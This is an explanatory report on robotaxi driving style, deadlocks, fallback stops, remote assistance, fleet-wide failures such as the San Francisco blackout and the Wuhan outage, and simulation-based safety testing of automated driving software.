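When a Waymo tied with another car at a four-way stop, it used to always let the other car go first, Katherine Bindley of the Wall Street Journal told NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). By late 2025 it was more likely to take its turn. Waymo wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive", Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, said in Bindley (2025), *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. He said Waymo needed the change to expand in San Francisco, because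 passive cars disrupt traffic. For example, a Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck now crosses a double yellow line to get around it, as a human would.

Other changes are harder to defend. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (June 2025) described Waymo cars starting to roll at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, told Bindley that a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had passed its front. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, watched a Waymo make an illegal U-turn and pulled it over, but state law did not yet let them ticket a car without a driver. Waymo says its cars are designed to respect the rules of the road, and Ludwick declined to discuss particular incidents. The company also cites 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but this figure does not separate the miles driven before the change in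 driving style from those driven after it.

A robotaxi that merges boldly relies on other drivers to brake in time. Suppose it pulls out at 4 m/s, 20 metres ahead of a car doing 12 m/s. If the driver reacts in one second, the gap has shrunk to 12 metres and the driver must brake at 2.7 m/s², which is firm but ordinary. A driver who was looking at a phone and reacts in two seconds has 4 metres left and must brake at 8 m/s², close to the limit of the tyres. If the robotaxi had waited for a 30-metre gap, the same distracted driver would have needed only 2.3 m/s². Passengers in the robotaxi don't notice the difference, and most such merges end without a crash.

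Assertiveness is easiest to justify when the robotaxi has priority, or an equal claim to it, and the other party is a driver who can see it and slow down gently, as when the robotaxi takes its turn at a four-way stop. Rolling towards someone on a crosswalk is not justified, because the car gains a second or so and the pedestrian, who may turn back for a dropped phone, bears all the risk. Crossing a double yellow line is acceptable only when the car's sensors reach far enough ahead that no oncoming driver has to brake.

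Some people on the road are not negotiating, such as the officers who ran the traffic break on Interstate 280. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a passenger's video in which the Waymo edges towards an opening near the patrol cars and then hesitates. Edging forward is a sensible way to find out whether ordinary drivers will make room, but not whether police will. A planner that can do this needs a list of people it must never try it with, with police and road workers at the top.

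Companies could settle much of the dispute with their own logs, which show how hard the next driver had to brake for each merge and turn a robotaxi made. A company could publish how often the required braking exceeded 3 metres per second squared, how often a pedestrian stopped or stepped back, and how long its cars waited before going. It should report all three for the same software version.

### When both cars wait

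Planners that expect cooperation can fail in a different way when two cars using them meet. *COSAFE* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two automated cars approaching an unsignalled junction on conflicting paths. Each car's safety software avoids a collision by braking, but neither can determine which car should go first, so each waits for the other.

When two human drivers are each waiting for the other to move, one soon goes first, partly because they differ in patience. Two robotaxis, however, may run identical software on nearly identical data. If both wait five seconds and then creep forward, each detects the other moving and stops again, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

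A 21-second video from Miami Beach seems to show such a standoff. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes two driverless Waymo cars stopped at a junction near Fifth Street and Alton Road, each apparently trying to turn, while traffic built up behind one of them. Then one turned right. The video does not show why the cars stopped, and Waymo had not responded when the article appeared.

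Some robotaxi standoffs are not deadlocks. Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds* describes two Waymo cars in San Francisco that touched and froze, and a third that stopped to wait for them until an employee arrived. The cars had stopped because of the contact, so a better rule for taking turns would not have freed them. It also would not have helped the many cars that stopped at dark signals during San Francisco's 2025 power cut.

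The simplest way to break a true deadlock is to have each car choose at random whether to start. Suppose two waiting cars each make this choice once a second, with even odds. Half the time exactly one of them goes and the deadlock ends. Otherwise both stay put, or both start and stop again. The chance that they are still stuck after five seconds is about 3 per cent. With four cars at a four-way stop, even odds would let exactly one go only a quarter of the time, so each car should have a lower probability of starting.

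Cars from the same company could do better by asking its servers what order to go in. Cars from different companies would need a shared protocol. Wang and colleagues instead have a roadside unit decide. Each automated car within range sends the unit its position, its planned path and a summary of what its sensors detect. The unit adds its own sensor data, predicts the next three seconds and checks for collisions, ignored stop signals, deadlocks and stalled cars. If it finds one of these hazards, it searches for a set of compatible paths and sends them to the cars at fault, which follow them instead of their own plans. The other cars keep to their original plans.

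In simulation with seven different driving systems, this cut safety violations by 88 per cent on average. It works only at junctions that have the equipment, and it depends on the unit's perception being accurate. It also cannot give orders to human drivers, who will make up most of the traffic for years. For now, each robotaxi needs its own way to break a tie. Developers can test this by having two copies of the same software arrive at a simulated four-way stop at the same instant and timing how long they take to clear it.

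## Stopping safely, calling for remote help, and failures of a whole fleet

A robotaxi can always stop when it meets something it cannot handle, such as a standoff over who goes first at a junction. A stopped car adds no energy of its own to a crash, but it is an obstacle in the road. In dense traffic, the harm it does depends on where it stops and how long it stays there.

### How the car chooses where to stop

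A robotaxi falls back to a minimal risk condition when a sensor or computer fails, when conditions leave the ODD, after a collision, or when the software cannot find an acceptable way forward. The planner then looks for the best place it can reach to stop, preferring an empty kerb to a traffic lane and a traffic lane to the middle of a junction. But to reach a better place, the car has to keep driving with the fault or uncertainty that triggered the fallback.

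Whether a faulty car should stop in its lane or drive on to the kerb depends partly on how long it would wait for help. In an invented example, a car with a faulty side sensor could drive slowly to an empty kerb 200 metres away, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash on the way. If it stops in its lane instead, the chance that another vehicle hits it is 1 in 500,000 for each minute it stands there. Stopping in the lane is safer if someone moves the car within five minutes. If help takes 20 minutes, a crash is four times as likely as it would be if the car drove to the kerb.

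The official definition does not require this comparison. According to Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, SAE's J3016 requires only that the stop reduce the risk of a crash, not that the remaining risk be the lowest available. The legal scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants SAE to add a minimum standard that a stop must meet to count. In Smith's view, a car arguably belongs at Level 3 if it simply pauses in a live lane to wait for advice where a human driver would not. Other people have to deal with the blocked lane until someone answers the car's request.

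### What remote staff can do

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that a truck must stay safe even if nobody answers its request for help, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo replied that its remote agents do not watch the cars continuously. Each request goes to whichever agent is free, and the software can reject the answer. Requests range from checking whether a car is clean to finding a way round an obstacle. The software may ask even when it could confidently proceed, and it usually resolves the question before the agent answers.

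Waymo's closest equivalent to remote driving is a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February, Waymo had used it only in training. Tesla gives its staff more control, letting them take over a stationary car as a last resort and drive it at up to 10 mph. This could clear a lane without anyone travelling to the car, but it requires a good connection and adds the risk that the remote driver will make a mistake.

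Advice can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, cites a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it wrong information. The report focuses largely on transmission delay, which averaged between 100 and 300 milliseconds each way. That delay is critical when someone is steering a car remotely. It hardly matters when a stopped car needs advice, but the wait for a free agent can last many minutes.

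Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time in February for more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars request help, and all seven companies refused to disclose that rate.

### The Cruise dragging

On October 2, 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a woman about 20 feet in San Francisco while heading for a better place to stop. Koopman reconstructs the crash from two reports that Cruise commissioned, which he warns probably show the company in the most favourable light.

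The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan in the next lane were waiting at a red light. After it turned green, the woman began crossing in the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. The robotaxi sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would leave the lane in time. She did, but oncoming traffic stopped her in front of the Nissan, which hit her at 21.7 mph and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. She entered it 0.78 seconds before the second impact. Braking at that moment would have prevented the robotaxi from hitting her, but it braked about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

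The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the woman underneath it, and began to pull over a twentieth of a second later. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between pulling over and staying put according to what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. The software had wrongly classified this collision as a side impact. The car didn't need to pull over, because it was already in the lane next to the kerb, but the software had its position wrong, according to CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*. The car reached 7.7 mph before a wheel slipped against the woman's legs. The software treated the slip as a vehicle fault and stopped the car, which might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

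Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving. Koopman recommends that cars wait briefly for remote staff after any detected collision. He suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have pushed Cruise to clear lanes quickly. But on a lane carrying 600 cars an hour, a 30-second wait would hold up five cars, a small delay that is worth accepting so a person can check the cameras.

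Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet running the same software and driving 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in early 2026, would cover that distance in 2.5 to 25 weeks. Cruise changed the software so that, in the same situation, the car would stay where it was.

Waymo's cars also pull over after detecting a collision, with or without confirmation from staff, according to the company's letter to Markey. This is sensible after a scrape with another car, but a reviewer should ask how the software rules out a person under the car, since the Cruise car's body blocked its lidar's view of much of that space. If the software cannot rule this out, the car should stay where it is until someone has looked.

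Cruise's staff failed too. Koopman finds that remote contractors seem to have known of the dragging almost at once, but he finds no sign that anyone working for Cruise called the emergency services, though a bystander did. Cruise first classed the event as a minor collision, and its crisis team did not establish that the car had dragged the woman until 3:45 the next morning. NHTSA later found that two of the company's crash reports had left out the dragging.

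### Blocking an ambulance

Shortly after 2 a.m. on March 1, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped sideways across the street partway through a U-turn, in front of an ambulance heading to a mass shooting downtown. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes the episode using a bystander's video, which Waymo and the police confirmed. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned a code on the car to reach Waymo's staff. He got in about 30 seconds later and needed nearly another minute to switch off the ADS and drive the car into a garage. Waymo says the whole episode lasted under three minutes. Even though the officer correctly followed Waymo's guide for emergency crews, moving the car took far longer than a human driver would need to get out of the way.

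The ambulance took another route, and city officials said this blockage did not affect patient care. The Austin Chronicle reports that four or five Waymo cars then lined up at a nearby junction, causing a second blockage, and ambulances queued behind them. Police and firefighters tried for several minutes to wave the cars on while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after responders contacted remote assistance. The city had expected Waymo to set up a geofence, an electronic boundary, to keep its cars at least 1,000 feet from the scene, but the one in place was much smaller.

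An officer who phones a company to get a car moved also has to prove who they are. After a fatal gas explosion in Dallas, a Waymo car reportedly blocked emergency crews for over three minutes while a remote dispatcher asked for an officer's identification. This account comes from OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026), an AI-generated summary, so the details need confirming. Regardless of those details, a company has to verify callers, because it cannot let anyone with a phone move its cars. It could do this in advance by giving each emergency dispatch centre a dedicated line with its own credentials.

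### Sorting the failures

Tandon and colleagues list eleven incidents and attribute each to perception, planning, control or a combination. They attribute seven at least partly to control, six to planning and five to perception. They describe the list as a small sample from inconsistent reporting, so these counts do not show how common each failure is.

Sorting failures by the part of the car at fault helps engineers find what to repair. This method puts the Cruise dragging under perception and control, for instance, and the Austin ambulance incident under perception and planning. But it leaves out failures in the company that operates the car. It puts the robotaxis that stopped together in North Beach in 2023 under control, with the remedy that a failed car should pull over before stopping. Better pull-over software would have reduced the harm, but it would not have restored the phone link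 that the cars had reportedly lost.

They recommend teaching cars to follow human instructions. One gesture-recognition system they cite takes about 0.6 seconds to read traffic controllers' signals and is correct almost 97 per cent of the time, but only under controlled conditions. The Austin responders, who were working at night in a crowd, needed cars that could recognize hand signals and a way to move the cars when recognition failed.

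### The San Francisco blackout

One cause can stop many cars at once because they share software, a phone network, a pool of staff and the same streets. If breakdowns were independent, a whole fleet would almost never stop together. For example, if each of 1,000 cars had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting stuck in any given hour, an average of one car would get stuck each hour, and ten or more would get stuck in the same hour about once in a thousand years.

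On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The company had introduced this check early in its deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages. This time, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Requests for confirmation spiked, and the backlog left some cars stopped in traffic. Waymo paused the service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

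The city said Waymo's cars had to be retrieved by hand at least 63 times, according to an account of a March 2026 hearing by SFCTA, its transportation authority. It also said at least three cars hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo apologised for the disruption. Soon after the blackout, a fire department spokesperson could not confirm the incidents at the fires, according to a news article reposted by Lightsource, so the evidence for them is the city's later account.

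SFCTA also describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure almost certainly counts stops rather than cars. Waymo had just over 800 cars in the whole Bay Area, according to Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, gives nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more, which is roughly two per car and at least 53 hours in total. Some of those stops may have been ordinary waits in the gridlock, which held up human drivers too, so the number does not measure how many times a robotaxi blocked the road.

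Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" in The Independent's *Waymos blocked roads and caused chaos during San Francisco power outage*, and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. Smith lists other possible causes, including a lost phone connection and cars that rejected the advice they received. Waymo blamed a backlog of requests, which supports Koopman's view. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking one another. Staff then have to free the cars in the right order, which is difficult if they handle each request separately.

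### How a queue for help grows

An invented example shows how quickly a backlog builds. A company has 40 staff on duty, and each can answer 30 requests an hour, or 1,200 between them. A blackout leads its 1,000 cars to send 2,000 requests in an hour. At the end of that hour 800 requests are waiting, and a new one at the back of the queue will wait 800 ÷ 1,200 of an hour, which is 40 minutes. (The match with the delayed ambulance is a coincidence.)

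This assumes a constant rate of requests. If each moving car sends two an hour and a stuck car sends none, the queue stops growing when 400 cars are stuck, because the other 600 send the 1,200 requests an hour that the staff can answer. The wait is then 20 minutes. But stuck cars block the street, and the cars behind them need help getting past. If that doubles the requests from each moving car, the queue levels off only when 700 cars are stuck, with a wait of 35 minutes. Calls from passengers and police add to the load. GSMinfo reports that San Francisco's emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times during the blackout and spent almost three hours on the line.

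Forty staff can support 600 cars if each car sends two requests an hour, so the company could send the other 400 to park at the kerb before they get stuck in traffic. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its staff are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. The company can also answer urgent requests first. If each answer takes two minutes, one of the 40 staff becomes free every three seconds on average, so a car blocking an ambulance would wait about three seconds instead of 40 minutes. This works only if the software or the police can flag the request as urgent.

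Extra staff would be idle on ordinary days, so sharing staff between cities is cheaper than hiring more. Waymo's 70 agents served six cities in February, so most of them could in principle help during a blackout in one city, although those certified for emergencies are all in the US-based half. Sharing doesn't help if a software fault or network failure affects every city at once.

### Wuhan

On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) describes a video in which a traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more. The police said that nobody was hurt and blamed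 a "system failure", but the investigation was still open.

Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed Lu Guanggu, a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. His calls to customer service went unanswered, and after about half an hour an automated message cited a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing close by. His 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Another passenger's screen displayed a message that the driving system had malfunctioned and staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Videos online appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis.

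The cause is still uncertain. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a broken link between the cars and Baidu's servers was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped at once. A faulty update sent to every car could have the same effect, so the timing alone does not establish the cause. Either way, the cars should have been able to pull over. Waymo and Zoox told Markey that their cars can pull over without a connection. A car that depends on its servers to leave a live lane has no working fallback when those servers fail. Lu's car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded.

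### The Fourth of July

On July 4, 2026, San Francisco's robotaxis got stuck again, in the crowds around the Golden Gate Bridge fireworks. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 Waymo cars were stuck in the only parking area for the show, while SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) puts the total at around a dozen. According to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026), Waymo blamed severe congestion, a very large number of travellers and unplanned road closures, and said that some cars ran out of charge while idling. Crews towed those cars away. The company reported no injuries.

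The mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote that the robotaxis were struggling with the growing traffic before the fireworks began, and that by the end they were stopped in travel lanes and shuttle buses were trapped in the gridlock. If he is right, the road closures cannot be the whole explanation. Human drivers leaving the show would have caused a long jam on their own, and nobody has published an estimate of how much the robotaxis added to it.

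One disabled robotaxi can hold up others behind it. A disabled Waymo stopped at a junction, and a line of other Waymo cars waited behind it instead of driving round, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Human drivers queued behind them until they realised the cars were not going to move. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, told KQED that when the first car in a line doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights". A robotaxi stuck behind another should therefore treat it as broken down after a short wait, and the company's servers should alert the waiting car when the one ahead is disabled.

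The empty batteries were avoidable. If a waiting car's computers, sensors and heating draw 3 kilowatts, for example, it uses 9 kilowatt-hours in three hours. A dispatcher who expects a three-hour jam can keep away from the event any car with less than that plus the charge it needs to reach a depot.

### Repairs by the companies, demands from the cities

After the blackout, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It told the March hearing that it had also adjusted its driving software, trained its emergency hotline staff further and set up a triage system for operational problems. These changes address the causes Waymo had described, but it declined to tell the supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many cars it runs per remote operator, or when it would have more capacity. The city therefore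 could not check whether the changes would be enough.

San Francisco officials said that clearing Waymo's disabled cars was not the city's job, and Waymo agreed that it relied too much on emergency crews. The officials also complained that Waymo was slow to reply, taking almost an hour in one case. During the blackout, Lurie had to contact Waymo's leadership himself to get the cars off the road, and he asked for a direct line, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo said in July that it had worked closely with the city's emergency operations centre, according to Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home*, but its cars still blocked the roads. A phone line can speed up recovery only after the cars are already in the jam, and the city now uses geofences to keep robotaxis away from large events.

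Lurie has since asked the state to make companies prove they are ready for crowds and changing traffic before deploying. Austin officials want faster geofences, better access to company data and a clearer way to cite driverless cars for violations. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to NHTSA, told NDTV's *Are Driverless Taxis Really The Future?* (2025) that the federal government should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

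Waymo stopped its San Francisco service again at about 11 a.m. on November 18, 2026, during heavy rain. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that several Waymo cars had already blocked flooded intersections. Forecasters had expected the rain, so the company could have paused service before the streets flooded.

### Testing the stop and the recovery

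A reviewer can ask the company to rehearse each of these failures before it happens on the road. Measurements from the rehearsals are more useful than a pass or fail result because they show how much worse conditions could get before the system breaks down.

| Test | How to run it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of network | Cut the data link to cars in the middle lane of a fast road, in a tunnel and at a junction, then to a whole simulated fleet | Share of cars that reach a kerb or shoulder unaided, and how long they take |
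| Mass requests | Without warning, send staff a simulated hour of requests from every car in a city, one in 50 of them involving an emergency vehicle | Typical and longest waits, with urgent requests counted separately |
| Failed signals | Simulate dark signals across a third of a city, with police directing traffic at some junctions | Requests per 100 crossings, with and without a data link |
| Crowd exit | Simulate the end of a fireworks show with closed exits, low batteries and one disabled robotaxi at the head of a line | Cars still in traffic lanes after 30 minutes, and the lowest remaining charge |
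| Clearing a lane | Ask officers who have had only the standard training to move a stopped car on a closed track | Time from the officer's first contact until the lane is clear |

The results of one test set the pass mark for another. In the invented company above, 1,000 cars each cross ten dark junctions an hour, which makes 10,000 crossings. Staff can answer 1,200 requests an hour, so the cars must ask for help at no more than 12 per cent of crossings. If they ask at 20 per cent of crossings in the signal test, the company has to improve the software, add staff or take cars off the road when the lights fail.

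Companies should report the slowest recoveries as well as the average. If 99 stops last one minute each and one lasts 40 minutes, the average is only 1.4 minutes, but the long stop may be in front of a fire station. Companies should time each stop from the moment the car blocks the lane, even if nobody has asked for help.

The company should also decide in advance when to pause the service, for example when urgent requests wait more than 30 seconds or any request waits more than five minutes. It should rehearse the pause too, because a thousand cars pulling over at once need a thousand legal places to stop, and in a city centre during a blackout many of those places will already be full. The reviewer should ask for a map of the places the company plans to use and how long its cars took to reach them in a rush-hour drill.

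## Testing with scenarios and simulation

Rehearsing a blackout shows how a company copes once its cars have stopped. The company also has to show that the cars drive acceptably the rest of the time, and it needs much of that evidence before it exposes the public to them. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted rules that require manufacturers of automated cars to use simulation, track tests and trials on real roads (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Most of the test miles are simulated. Waymo (2026) describes billions of virtual miles, far more than its cars have driven on real roads.

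### What each kind of test can reveal

The simplest method is to replay a log. Engineers feed the sensor recordings from a past drive into new software and compare its output with what happened. This works well for testing perception, because the recording contains real glare, rain and crowds, and the car's next move doesn't affect whether the software detects a pedestrian in a given frame. It works poorly for testing planning, because recorded traffic can't react to the new software's decisions. Suppose the robotaxi braked in the recording and a van pulled out in front of it. If the new software doesn't brake, the recorded van pulls out anyway and the two collide in the replay, though a real van driver might have waited.

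A scenario library starts from defined situations instead. Engineers take a situation such as a cut-in, choose its variables and run the software through many combinations. They can repeat any case exactly after a software change. But a cut-in with five variables, each at ten values, takes 100,000 runs, and adding a second car with three such variables raises that to 100 million. Developers therefore test a sample, and regulators pick a short list. DGITM (2025), the French government's transport directorate, describes UN work that would make about ten "essential" scenarios compulsory and match each family of scenarios to a suitable method, such as an audit, a simulation, a track test or a public-road test.

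Closed-track tests use a real car with real brakes, tyres and sensors, while dummies on low robot platforms stand in for pedestrians and other cars. These tests can expose errors in a simulator's model of the vehicle, such as assuming that the brakes respond sooner than they do. But each run takes time to set up, so teams can do relatively few, and they cannot surround the car with dozens of impatient drivers.

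For that, engineers need simulated traffic that reacts to the car. It can show what the car does when drivers in a queue won't let it in, or how its braking spreads to the cars behind. Waymo builds some of these scenes from its own logs. Its engineers can give the car a different route to find out whether it could safely have gone first instead of yielding, and they can rearrange the signals and the other road users. As with the merging planners, the results depend on how the simulated drivers behave.

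### Why ordinary simulation finds so few crashes

Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs in one simulated run out of 10,000, and 5 per cent of these cut-ins end in a crash. The crash probability *p* is 0.0001 × 0.05, or 5 in a million. To estimate it within 30 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, engineers need about

*n* = (1.96/0.3)² × (*w*/*p* − 1)

runs, where *w* is the weight they give each crash. In ordinary simulation every crash counts as one, so *w* = 1 and *n* is about 8.5 million. Those runs would produce about 43 crashes. The precision comes almost entirely from the 43, and the rest of the computing only serves to find them.

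Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the test and weights each run to correct for this. A run's weight, *w*, is its probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the test. If the engineers raise cut-ins from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, each crash that follows a cut-in has a weight of 0.001. The formula then gives about 8,500 runs, which also contain about 43 crashes. These add up to 0.043 weighted crashes, and dividing by 8,500 gives the same rate as before, 5 in a million.

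The correction works only if the engineers know how often the situation really occurs. If dangerous cut-ins happen once in 5,000 runs' worth of real driving, the true crash probability is 10 in a million. If the engineers assumed a different rate, their estimate will be wrong, and no number of extra runs will reveal the mistake.

A cause of crashes that nobody thought to amplify is harder to notice. Suppose pedestrians hidden behind buses cause another 5 crashes per million runs. A set of 8,500 runs has only about a 4 per cent chance of containing one. The other 96 per cent of the time, the engineers would report roughly 5 crashes in a million, with a narrow margin of error, when the true rate is 10. The method is still unbiased in the statistical sense, because the few sets that do contain such a crash give estimates that are far too high. But a company that runs only one test campaign will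 probably get the low estimate.

Heavy traffic complicates the weighting because each run's weight is a product of ratios, one for every choice whose probability the test changed. If engineers altered the behaviour of thirty cars several times a second, the weights would vary so much that a single run could dominate the estimate. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) describes the usual remedy of altering only the critical choices and leaving everything else natural.

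The speedup from sampling rare events more often depends heavily on how much the test has to vary. *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020) cites work that made evaluating lane changes 2,000 to 20,000 times faster. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), which modelled how all the surrounding vehicles drive, obtained only 2 to 20 times as many rare events as ordinary sampling.

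### The Michigan assessment

Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan, who criticize safety standards for neglecting the surrounding traffic, designed an assessment that outsiders can run without knowing how the software works. Its Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving exam, with set situations at several levels of difficulty. Its Driving Intelligence Test has the car drive freely in a simulated town and uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate.

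Liu and colleagues tried both tests on Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, for city roads with a 30 mph limit, in daylight and fair weather. The exam covered 14 driving skills. For cut-ins, the team took 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and calculated how hard the car would have to brake at each combination of distance and relative speed. They discarded the trivial cases and those in which no human could have avoided a collision, then sampled the rest, drawing most heavily from the most dangerous. Autoware drove each case three times and failed the skill if it collided in any run.

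| Driving skill | Runs | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a cut-in | 108 | 0 |
| Following another car | 120 | 0 |
| Responding to a car drifting over from the next lane | 108 | 0 |
| Yielding to a person on a crosswalk | 150 | 0 |
| Dealing with a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane | 252 | 0 |
| Obeying a traffic light | 120 | 0 |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 273 | 2.6% |
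| Responding to a right-turning vehicle | 216 | 2.8% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 120 | 6.7% |
| Turning right | 111 | 32.4% |
| Responding to a vehicle entering a roundabout | 222 | 45.9% |
| Responding to a left-turning vehicle | 297 | 55.6% |
| Responding to an oncoming car in its lane | 153 | 71.2% |
| Responding to a person crossing away from a crosswalk | 99 | 78.8% |

Autoware therefore passed 6 of the 14. The percentages are not road crash rates, since the team chose hard cases on purpose.

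Several of Autoware's passes also look poor. It over-reacted to the cut-in in 81 per cent of runs, kept conservative gaps when following, and usually waited several seconds to move after a pedestrian had left the crosswalk. But when a car drifted over from the next lane, Autoware left margins that the team rated aggressive in 51 per cent of runs. Over-reacting to a cut-in can cause a rear-end crash in a tight queue, but such a crash could not occur in this exam because the cut-in case involves only two cars. The car cutting in also holds a constant speed and never responds to the robotaxi, a simplification that makes the case easy to repeat on a track.

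The Driving Intelligence Test simulates Mcity, the university's test town, with six signalled junctions, three roundabouts and a stream of other drivers who make human mistakes. At each critical moment, the software picks the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and raises the odds that it does something dangerous, while every other driver behaves naturally. Over about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours on cloud servers, Autoware crashed an estimated 3.01 times per 1,000 miles. That is about a thousand times the rate for human drivers in Michigan crash records, which is 3.00 per million miles. Crash records leave out many light bumps that a simulator counts, but that cannot explain such a large difference.

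The laps exposed faults that the exam had missed. At a small roundabout, Autoware replanned its path when a car edged in, then stopped and stayed stuck. The developers fixed this after the team reported it. At roundabouts where Autoware had priority, it did not react to drivers who were clearly not going to yield until they were in its path. It also stopped during a left turn on a green light, blocking the traffic behind it, because its prediction software ignored traffic lights and so forecast that a car facing a red light would drive through.

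The roundabout bug also undermines an assumption behind the exam. To claim 95 per cent confidence from a few dozen cases, the team assume that a car which passes one case will pass others within a certain range of it, and they narrow that range for harder cases. In the cut-in example they set the chance of a hidden failure within the range to zero. But Autoware froze only when the two cars were in one relative position, and a neighbouring test case would not have revealed the bug.

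### What the scores say about commercial cars

The team then tested two real cars on the Mcity track. One was a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5, a driver-assistance product that its owner must supervise. Driving at about 20 mph, it faced five cases of an oncoming dummy car turning left across its path and five of a dummy child crossing away from a crosswalk, with at least one of each at every risk level. It avoided a collision in all ten. Autoware had crashed in most of its simulated runs on the same two skills.

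Ten passes are weak evidence, because a car that failed one such case in four would still pass all ten about 6 per cent of the time. The test also covered only two skills, in an otherwise empty street, on one version of the software. It does show, as Liu and colleagues say, that outsiders can test a commercial car on a track without the maker's data.

The other car was a Lincoln fitted with Autoware. It drove on the empty track while a computer supplied virtual traffic, and it crashed in much the same ways as in the simulation. In one run, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln slowed but still hit it. In both the track tests and the simulated town, the team bypassed Autoware's perception and gave the software the exact position of every road user, so its crash rate doesn't include the additional crashes that perception errors would cause.

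Autoware's rate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles is not a reasonable estimate for robotaxi fleets. At that rate, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have about 12,000 crashes a week, too many to go unnoticed. Liu and colleagues chose Autoware because it is available to researchers, and they say it may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. The test also used one short circuit with three roundabouts, which Autoware handles badly, so the rate would probably be lower in a town without roundabouts.

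The method could transfer, but not easily. A track test requires only a car, but the laps in the simulated town require a copy of the car's software that can run in the simulator, which only the company can supply.

### Searching for failures

Engineers who want to fix software rather than score it can search for failures directly, without the weights. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) describes a tool called Foresee that starts from simulated drives in which nothing went wrong. It projects the paths of the tested car and its neighbours and ranks the moments when a small change would have made them collide. It then cuts out a few seconds around each top-ranked moment and runs four altered copies, in which the nearest vehicle is a different model or steers at a different angle.

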